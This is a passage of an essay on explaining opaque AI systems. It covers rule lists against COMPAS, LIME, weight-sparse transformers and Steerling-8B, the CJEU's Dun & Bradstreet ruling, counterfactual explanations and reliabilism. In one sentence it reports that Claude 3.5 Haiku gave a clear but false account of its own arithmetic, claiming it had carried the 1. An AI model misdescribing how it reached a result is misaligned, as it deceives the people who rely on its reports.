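The examples show convincingly that training is hard to predict, but people can often explain a process that they can't predict by eye. The population formula is an example. If we write x as the square of the sine of an angle, the angle doubles each year, which explains why the formula is so sensitive to its starting value. The starting values 0.51 and 0.52 correspond to angles about 0.57° apart, and ten doublings widen that gap to 587°, more than a full turn.

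Researchers have explained some of the effects of starting weights in a similar way. A poor choice can put many neurons in a range where their output barely responds to their input. The weights connected to those neurons then hardly change, so learning stalls. Stein and Raidl describe this mechanism themselves, and they suggest that researchers may make progress by finding the right level of detail, as biologists do when they follow populations instead of individual animals. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will predict the path of each weight, but much less reason to think that the main patterns of training will stay unexplained. It also leaves open how well people can understand the finished network.

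### Yampolskiy's claim that some decisions can't be explained

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) makes the boldest claim. He argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He accepts that narrow systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are fully explainable, but he is concerned with superintelligent AI that acts in new and unrestricted situations.

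Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a network that decides on mortgages from 100 facts about each applicant. A full account of the weights would be useless to the applicant. He says that naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But an explanation can be accurate without naming everything that contributed. Cara's vote contributed to the count, yet "Ana and Ben both voted for it" accurately explained why the proposal passed. If two facts about an applicant guarantee a refusal whatever the other 98 are, a lender can explain the refusal accurately by naming those two. Whether such a pair exists depends on the network and the applicant.

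His more general argument treats explanation as compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model without losing anything relevant, and it has been proved that no method can shorten every string of digits. This is the counting argument again, and it has the same gap: it shows that some strings can't be shortened, but doesn't show that the decisions of an advanced AI are among them. Yampolskiy replies that an AI limited to explainable decisions would have to pass up better ones. That might be true of some tasks, but he doesn't show that the best decisions are usually incompressible.

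He also argues that people may not be clever enough to follow a correct explanation, and predicts a barrier to understanding any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ is a comparison between people, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a certain score. A gap in ability could still be a serious obstacle. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have learned part of what a stronger player had discovered. This is some evidence about the size of the gap, though chess is a narrow case.

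Yampolskiy finds further support in theorems about what computers can't do. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Theorems like this don't apply directly to one pass through a fixed network, which always stops because it has a fixed number of layers. A computer stores each input with a limited number of digits, so there are only finitely many inputs of a given size. Someone with enough time could answer any question about which outputs occur by trying every input. The questions that Barceló and colleagues and Adolfi and colleagues studied take a lot of computation in the worst case, but they are all decidable.

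A chatbot that writes notes to itself and runs programs comes closer to Turing's case, at least if its memory has no limit. Even then, his theorem only rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. People regularly prove that particular programs will stop.

Undecidability affects the search for short explanations because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers therefore have no general procedure for checking whether a network has a shorter description than the one they have. They can show that a short explanation exists by finding it, but to show that a decision will never have one, they would need a proof about that particular system. Yampolskiy doesn't give such a proof.

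## Recidivism rules and sparse transformers built to be readable

Developers can train a model that is short enough to read, instead of searching a finished network for a short explanation. If such models work as well as opaque ones, opacity is a design choice, and people can ask developers to choose differently.

The best-known test case comes from American criminal justice, where judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in decisions about bail and parole. The score draws on more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that anyone could read would predict re-arrest as well. From records in Broward County, Florida, their program CORELS produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

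1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for rule 1 but fits rule 2, so the list predicts arrest. His age and record alone determine the result, so his sex made no difference. He can also see that the result would have changed if he had one fewer offence or were 24, because he would then have reached rule 4.

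In tests on people whose records CORELS had not used, its lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both were wrong about a third of the time, so a readable model isn't necessarily a good one, but its faults are easier to see. For a woman with two prior offences, the list predicts no arrest at 20, arrest from 21 to 23, and no arrest again at 24. It is hard to believe that the risk of arrest really changes this way with age, and a defence lawyer could quickly spot the problem. COMPAS may contain something just as odd, but defendants have no way to check.

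The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin worked on CORELS and is a leading critic of black boxes in such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. So the comparison with COMPAS mainly shows that courts don't need a secret formula. The better evidence on whether they need a complex one is that CORELS also matched random forests, which combine the votes of too many decision trees for anyone to read.

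Rudin adds that long questionnaires are more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of 130-question forms will contain at least one error.

### A list that comes with a proof

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, like finding the smallest explanation of a network, because the number of possible lists grows extremely fast. But CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, for a total of 0.36. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35%, later rules can't undo those mistakes, because the first rule that fits a person determines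 their classification. The total for that list is therefore at least 0.37, so CORELS discards every list that begins with those two rules. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, it usually found the best list in seconds and proved within about ten minutes that no better one existed.

The rule list is a counterexample to the claim that learning from data always produces opacity. Anyone can see why it gives a certain prediction, and training produced it because no other list made from the same candidate rules scores better. The list doesn't refute Stein and Raidl's argument that training is unpredictable, since that argument concerned networks trained by adjusting many weights little by little.

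### Whether a stand-in can explain a black box

People often try to explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that this can't work for high-stakes decisions. If the second model always agreed with the black box, courts could use it instead. If it agrees only, say, 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people who rely on it don't know which ones.

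Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the two models work the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal record. Even then, COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can disadvantage a group without using race. Likewise, the counting and comparing networks gave the same four answers by different methods.

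By "explanations" Rudin means stand-in models, and her argument succeeds against those. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, like the one that named only Ana's and Ben's votes.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends the stand-ins too. He accepts that they compute something different from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but he argues that they can still give people real understanding. Scientists deliberately use false models, which they call idealisations. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't attract each other, yet learning it helps students understand gases better. Biologists use a model of an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food.

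Fleisher's main example is a method called LIME. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the black box on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The sum is a false description of how the black box works, but it is simple, and its zero weights show which inputs hardly mattered. It also isolates one pattern from the many in a large network. In one case, LIME revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

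If the CORELS list were a black box, LIME might attribute the 22-year-old's predicted arrest to his youth and his record. That explanation is right for men with two prior offences, since the list predicts arrest until they turn 24, but it is misleading for a woman with the same record, because her prediction changes from no arrest to arrest when she turns 21.

So people can learn something true from a false model, as Fleisher says, if they know where it applies. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down. LIME gives its users a warning if it can't find a sum that fits reasonably well, but a defendant who receives one of its explanations usually can't tell how far to trust it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has never required explanations to be strictly true, and tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

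The kind of explanation needed depends largely on its purpose. An engineer who learns about the snow can test the program on wolves photographed in summer, but a prisoner who wants to challenge a parole decision needs to know the actual reason for it. In cases like the prisoner's, Rudin's advice to use a readable model is better, if one exists and is accurate enough.

### Tables, images and text

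Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as ages, debts and arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Her team gained far more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data that they could correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box and explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, and Rudin reports that it performed as well as the black boxes.

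She also gives a general reason to expect this. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large, varied set of good models will probably include a readable one. That is plausible but doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets, where a perfect score is 1. The better of two traditional readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets, but 0.10 and 0.19 below it on the other two. The paper's own method, a neural network made readable with a sparse autoencoder, came within about 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and about 0.06 on the seventh. However, it is readable only if the autoencoder's features are accurately labelled, which is often doubtful.

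Readable models can also take longer to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model as small as possible took much longer to train.

Deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), but additive models like the one in the FICO competition can compete with them on tabular data, especially small datasets. Boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are generally the most accurate models for tabular data, but they are harder to read than a single tree.

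For images, Rudin's colleagues built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. It might report that a bird's throat resembles that of a known clay-colored sparrow, and this comparison determines the answer. The network was about as accurate as the black boxes it was based on. But it computes the resemblance with an ordinary deep network, so only the last step is readable.

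Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate readable models are for the same task. It might be better to start with the weaker rule, because it would show how often readable models are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a black box, but her examples were mostly classifications and risk scores, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can do what a chatbot does.

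### A transformer with most of its weights removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the transformer but tried to make its insides simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with few connections and discourages superposition.

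Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they used a second program to search for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and the channels that carry values between layers) that could do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. The set had to reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

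In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works like this:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
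3. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

When the researchers disabled the nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the model alone, it did much worse at the tasks.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, the circuit can distinguish two open brackets among ten tokens, which average 0.2, from one, which averages 0.1. But two brackets among 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that it did. Ordinary models of similar ability did too, so what the researchers learned from the sparse model apparently applied to others.

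For a given total number of weights, a sparser model is easier to read but predicts text less well. Making the model larger can improve both, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues described the same limit in November 2026.

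Even the small models are mostly unexplained. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably interpret about 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model, 10% in another, and about 1% in an ordinary model trained for comparison.

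The method of isolating circuits may also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. But he also used the search program to look for a circuit that did an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned it.

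In another test, the model read a sentence mentioning two people and had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. Drori isolated circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely on sentences about two men or two women. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have been doing something else. Drori attributes the failure to the method used to search for circuits rather than to sparse training. He also froze the unwanted nodes at zero instead of at their average values, and later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits.

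Gao and colleagues also propose a way to use sparse models without replacing ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. If this works for harder tasks, developers might have to do sparse training only for the behaviours they most need to understand, such as deception. The experiment so far covers two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

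### Steerling-8B and its unnamed concepts

The company Guide Labs took a cheaper approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. They then placed a layer of concepts between an otherwise fairly ordinary transformer and its output. The score of each possible token y is a sum of three parts:

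score of y = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts are the labelled ones. The unknown concepts, of which there are about three times as many, are patterns the model learns in training without labels. The remainder is whatever neither kind captures.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores, but this figure includes unknown concepts. Suppose named concepts contribute 2.1 to a token's score, unknown concepts 1.4, and the remainder 0.5. Concepts then account for 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%, although named concepts account for only 52.5%. Removing the remainder would have raised the reported figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

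The sum also explains only the last step. A user can learn that a certain concept made a word more likely, but not how the transformer computed which concepts were active, because its billions of weights are no easier to read than usual. The bird classifier had the same limitation. Sparse transformers are readable at earlier steps too, which may be part of why they need so much more compute.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from making the model readable. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of tests, while Llama 3 8B scored 55.4%.

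Madsen and colleagues' smaller experiments are a fairer comparison, because they trained models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same with scale. The reduction may also depend on the design. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that concept layers often reduce accuracy because they discard information that no concept covers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compared several designs based on the small model GPT-2. A design that let the remainder reuse information about concepts did better than a Steerling-like design that discouraged this.

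Steerling's training supports part of Stein and Raidl's argument. Language models of its type learn by filling in hidden words, and Madsen and colleagues gradually hid more of the text as training went on. This had helped slightly in small trials. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. Nobody had foreseen this, although the developers had designed the model to be readable and knew every detail of the procedure. They found an explanation afterwards by continuing training from the final version with two schedules. The score fell from 29.8% to 28.0% with heavy hiding and rose to 41.6% with a balanced mixture.

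## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

People rarely get to choose whether a decision about them is made with a readable or an opaque model. But in the European Union they can demand an explanation of certain automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what such an explanation must contain.

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit assessment, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

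The company had disclosed a score to CK and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this didn't explain how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then took the council to court.

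The Vienna court that heard her case found that the information CK had received was not just vague but contradicted the refusal. According to that information, her credit was very good, yet she had been refused because she was assessed as not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. The court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value (a formula might treat everyone aged 30 to 39 alike). To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Such disclosure could expose other people's data as well as trade secrets, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how far her right to an explanation went.

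CK could not get an explanation because the scoring method was kept secret. Nothing in these facts suggests that it was too complicated for people to understand, and the expert expected a formula with factors and intervals, which a person could read. But the CJEU's answer also covers complicated systems.

### What counts as meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The CJEU held that this is a real right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest such a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

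A company can't meet the duty to explain just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing.

The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that is clear but misdescribes how a result was reached, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1. If the Vienna court confirmed that there had been two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the one that led to the refusal, and why that result differed from the one it had sent to CK.

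In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. That ruling had already dealt with an objection Dun & Bradstreet could have raised, that it had only supplied a score and the phone company had made the decision.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

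This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, since a court can check the explanation against the formula even if CK never sees it. It helps less with complexity, since a judge can't interpret a large network's weights any better than its developers can.

### A second right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives its current wording. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what role the AI system played and "the main elements of the decision taken".

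Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose file a bank employee looked at before refusing a loan. But its wording doesn't clearly cover how the system works. An applicant might learn that her score decided the outcome without learning what lowered the score. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is how the CJEU interpreted the GDPR.

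The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to an article published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the right is therefore likely to have limited practical effect.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, but an amendment that summer postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list that includes credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. But the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation seems to have kept its date of August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules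 that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

The amendment also exempts systems already in use before the new date from the Act's rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that introduced a scoring system in 2027 and did not significantly change its design might never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though it could still have to give one under the GDPR.

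### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

The CJEU also suggested that, in a case like CK's, a court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a similar form, the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change to the facts that would have reversed the decision.

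Here is an invented lender's formula:

score = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 6 × late payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 20. Dana earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has made two late payments. Her score is 20 + 6 − 12 = 14, so the lender refuses her. If a score is g points short and a factor has weight w, changing that factor by g/|w| in the right direction is enough. Dana is 6 points short, which gives three possibilities:

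| Change | Size of the change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| higher monthly income | 6/10, or €600 | 20 |
| longer at the same address | 6/2, or 3 years | 20 |
| fewer late payments | 6/6, or 1 payment | 20 |

Which change is smallest depends on the units. The change in income is only 0.6 in thousands of euros, but 600 in euros. Wachter and her colleagues therefore divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. If the typical variation is €500, 5 years and 1 late payment, the three changes come to 1.2, 0.6 and 1. Dana would then hear that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for three more years. If incomes typically varied by €1,500, the change in income would come to 0.4, and she would hear about her income instead, even though the formula is the same.

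Counterfactuals are very useful for opaque systems because people can check them without understanding the model, by running it again with the changed facts. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change can be hard in a network with hidden layers, but a change can reverse the decision even if a smaller one would too. Counterfactuals can also point people to errors. If one of Dana's late payments belongs to someone with a similar name, she now knows that correcting the record is enough to reverse the decision.

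But each counterfactual leaves out a lot. Dana's late payments took 12 points off her score, which she wouldn't guess from a sentence about her address. She also doesn't learn why the lender counts years at an address, even though doing so disadvantages people who recently moved to the country. The lender could avoid that subject without saying anything false by telling applicants only about late payments.

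Counterfactuals can also mislead people who take them as advice. Suppose Dana moves to another city for a job that pays €600 more. Her score is then 26 + 0 − 12 = 14, the same as before. The explanation was correct only if everything else stayed the same, including the formula, which the lender may have changed by the time she reapplies. With a network, even a bigger change in the right direction can fail, as in the counting network, which switches on when one input comes on and off again when the second does.

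It is debatable whether a counterfactual explains the procedure "actually applied", since it describes only what the model would have done with other inputs. For a weighted sum like Dana's, listing all three changes comes close to explaining the procedure. The list shows that one late payment counts as much as €600 of monthly income or three years at an address. That is most of the formula, and most of what a lender might want to keep secret. For a complicated network, the same list might hold only for people very similar to Dana. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether such information was clear enough for CK.

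### Whether an impossible demand lapses

Even if some of a model's workings will always be beyond human understanding, a lender can still be asked for an explanation, because it can say which data it used and provide accurate counterfactuals for any model it can run. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, which is a good reason not to demand a complete account of a large network, but the CJEU didn't demand one.

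The argument also leaves out the lender's choice of model. A restaurant that can't find out what is in a sauce must still tell customers about allergens, because it can serve a different sauce. Similarly, a lender that can't give the required explanation with one model can use another, or have a person decide.

In *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, accepts that opacity is a structural feature of systems that push the limits of optimisation. But he argues that people must be able to question the decisions and that someone must answer for them. He says a person has no meaningful way to appeal if nobody can explain why a system refused them a loan. This is slightly overstated, because CK could challenge incorrect data, or the mismatch between two assessments, without an explanation of the model. But if all the data were correct and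 she thought the assessment itself was unreasonable, she would need to know the reasons for it.

### Whether to bar opaque systems

If an opaque model can't provide those reasons, a government could bar it from decisions that need them, much as Rudin proposes barring opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. The philosopher Scott Robbins reaches a similar conclusion in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) by distinguishing outputs that people can check from those they can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can do a biopsy, so Robbins sees no ethical need to know why the program suspected cancer. But nobody can check in this way whether a hiring program picked the best candidate or whether a lender was right to refuse someone, so people have to judge the considerations behind the decision.

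A lender can see whether the people it lends to repay, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The phone company couldn't find out whether CK would have paid her €10 a month, because it refused her the contract.

Robbins doesn't think post hoc explanations help. People use machine learning to find patterns they can't put into words, so an explanation in words is a translation. He argues that nobody can judge a translation without knowing the original language. He also cites an experiment in which explanations from a popular method called SHAP confused people with advanced mathematical training and didn't improve their performance on a classification task.

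The comparison with translation proves less than Robbins thinks. Someone who knows no German can test a translated recipe by cooking it. Researchers likewise tested their account of Haiku's answer about Dallas by changing the Texas features. A lender can test a counterfactual by running the model on it.

Robbins makes a stronger point about discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still use a combination of address, name and other facts as a proxy for it, and an explanation in familiar terms might not reveal this. But a readable formula can also contain a proxy, and the years at an address in Dana's score might be one. If auditors know which group each applicant belongs to, they can also compare refusal rates without understanding the model. This wouldn't explain why the lender refused a particular applicant, but it could reveal a pattern that no individual explanation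 would show.

Robbins concludes that people should avoid black boxes whenever they need to interpret the result. How good this advice is depends on what they would lose by following it. Credit scoring uses tables of facts about people, and with this kind of data readable models are often nearly as accurate as the best black boxes, so a ban would probably do little harm. Banning opaque systems that analyze medical scans could lead to deaths, and doctors can often check those results by other means.

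### Reliability in place of reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. The philosopher Juan Durán defends a similar attitude to algorithms, which he calls computational reliabilism. It began as a theory about computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that people can gain knowledge from a simulation they can't fully follow, and gives four grounds for considering one reliable: testing of the program and its results, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine learning, arguing that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the algorithm did so.

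In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this to medicine. They argue that doctors can be justified in believing the results of a reliable black box, but they accept that this alone doesn't justify acting on them. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between justified belief and justified action. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

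A calculation shows why reliability alone wouldn't satisfy someone like CK. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a contract, of whom 100 would fail to pay, and a score classifies 95% of each group correctly:

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail to pay | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Would pay | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

The score is correct for 95% of applicants, but half of the people it refuses would have paid. The company may be quite happy with it. A refused applicant wants to know which half she is in, and she can't work that out from the 95% figure. An explanation might help her, for instance by showing that the score relied on an old debt she had already repaid.

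Lenders also can't fill in the first column of this table from their own records, which cover only the people they accepted. Reliability is therefore hardest to prove for refusals, the decisions people most want to contest.

In science, opacity often matters much less. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that it is harmless when a network only provides a lead that researchers then justify in another way. In one of his examples, from knot theory, researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used them to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples, and proved a corrected version.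 The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the theorem.

Duede's other example is about predicting where aftershocks will occur after an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a network scored 0.85. From this, researchers learned that the theory was missing something. They compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Again, the improved theory needed its own supporting evidence.

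Duede doesn't extend this to high-stakes decisions based directly on a network's output. For those, he thinks accuracy on past cases isn't enough and people generally need to understand how the network works. He and Durán disagree about how far reliability can justify a result. CK's score went through no later check, such as a proof or biopsy, before the refusal, so Duede's argument gives her no reason to accept it without an explanation.

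### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

A bank clerk who refuses a loan can't describe what her neurons did, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations. John Zerilli and three colleagues asked in 2018 whether it is a double standard to demand more of algorithms. The sociologist Elena Esposito, who cites them in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), thinks it is. People want algorithms to reveal the process behind their conclusions, but accept a plausible description from a human.

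European law treats human and automated decisions differently. If a clerk had refused CK's contract on her own judgement, the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions wouldn't have applied. There are good reasons for the difference. A credit agency's formula may judge millions of people, so a single mistake can affect far more of them than one clerk's prejudice. The formula is also easier to investigate, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it in seconds with one fact about the applicant changed, while nobody can put the clerk back in the same state of mind to repeat her decision that way.

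The charge would be fairer if the CJEU had demanded every step of the computation, which would be like asking the clerk to account for every neuron. The court asked for the reasons in a form that people can use, as a good employer would expect of the clerk.

Esposito goes further and separates explanation from transparency altogether. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never transfers a thought from one mind to another. Each person forms their own thoughts in response to what the other says. On this view, an explanation is a reformulation that answers someone's request, and it succeeds if they understand enough to respond or object. Fazi doubts that networks can be explained to people, because the two share no experience. Esposito's account offers a useful reply. If Luhmann is right, people manage to explain themselves to each other without sharing their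 thoughts either.

However, Esposito also says that an explanation need not tell the user how the machine works, which leaves room for false explanations. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a clear, detailed but false account of her score, she could have understood it and objected to it, but the reasons she disputed would have played no part in the refusal. Esposito and the CJEU both quote the same EU guidelines, under which companies needn't give a complex explanation of their algorithms. But the CJEU also requires the explanation to describe what the company "actually applied", a condition missing from Esposito's account. A reformulation can therefore leave out the machine's inner steps, but it has to be true. Esposito does point out that even a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the algorithm responsibly.

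### Institutions that work around opacity

Governments have long had to act on processes that nobody could fully follow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that managing this kind of ignorance has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century. Rulers can't be everywhere, so they set up bureaucracies, which are themselves hard to follow. States then add auditors to monitor the officials, records to establish what happened, and courts to settle disputes about the facts.

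CK's case shows that this approach can work, but few people would go as far as she did over a €10 phone contract. A court noticed that the company's account didn't match the result, even though she never saw the formula. Getting a ruling on what she was entitled to know involved a data protection authority, a city council, an expert and three courts, and more than five years passed between the first court's decision and the CJEU's.

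Schliesser thinks large language models will make such work harder, partly because they replace steps that people could follow. He especially worries that it will be harder to learn from failures. After a plane crash, investigators study the flight recorder and reassemble the wreckage to work out what went wrong. When a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be able to identify the harmful output without being sure which instructions or internal states caused it. Schliesser knows of no equivalent of a flight recorder for these models, and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

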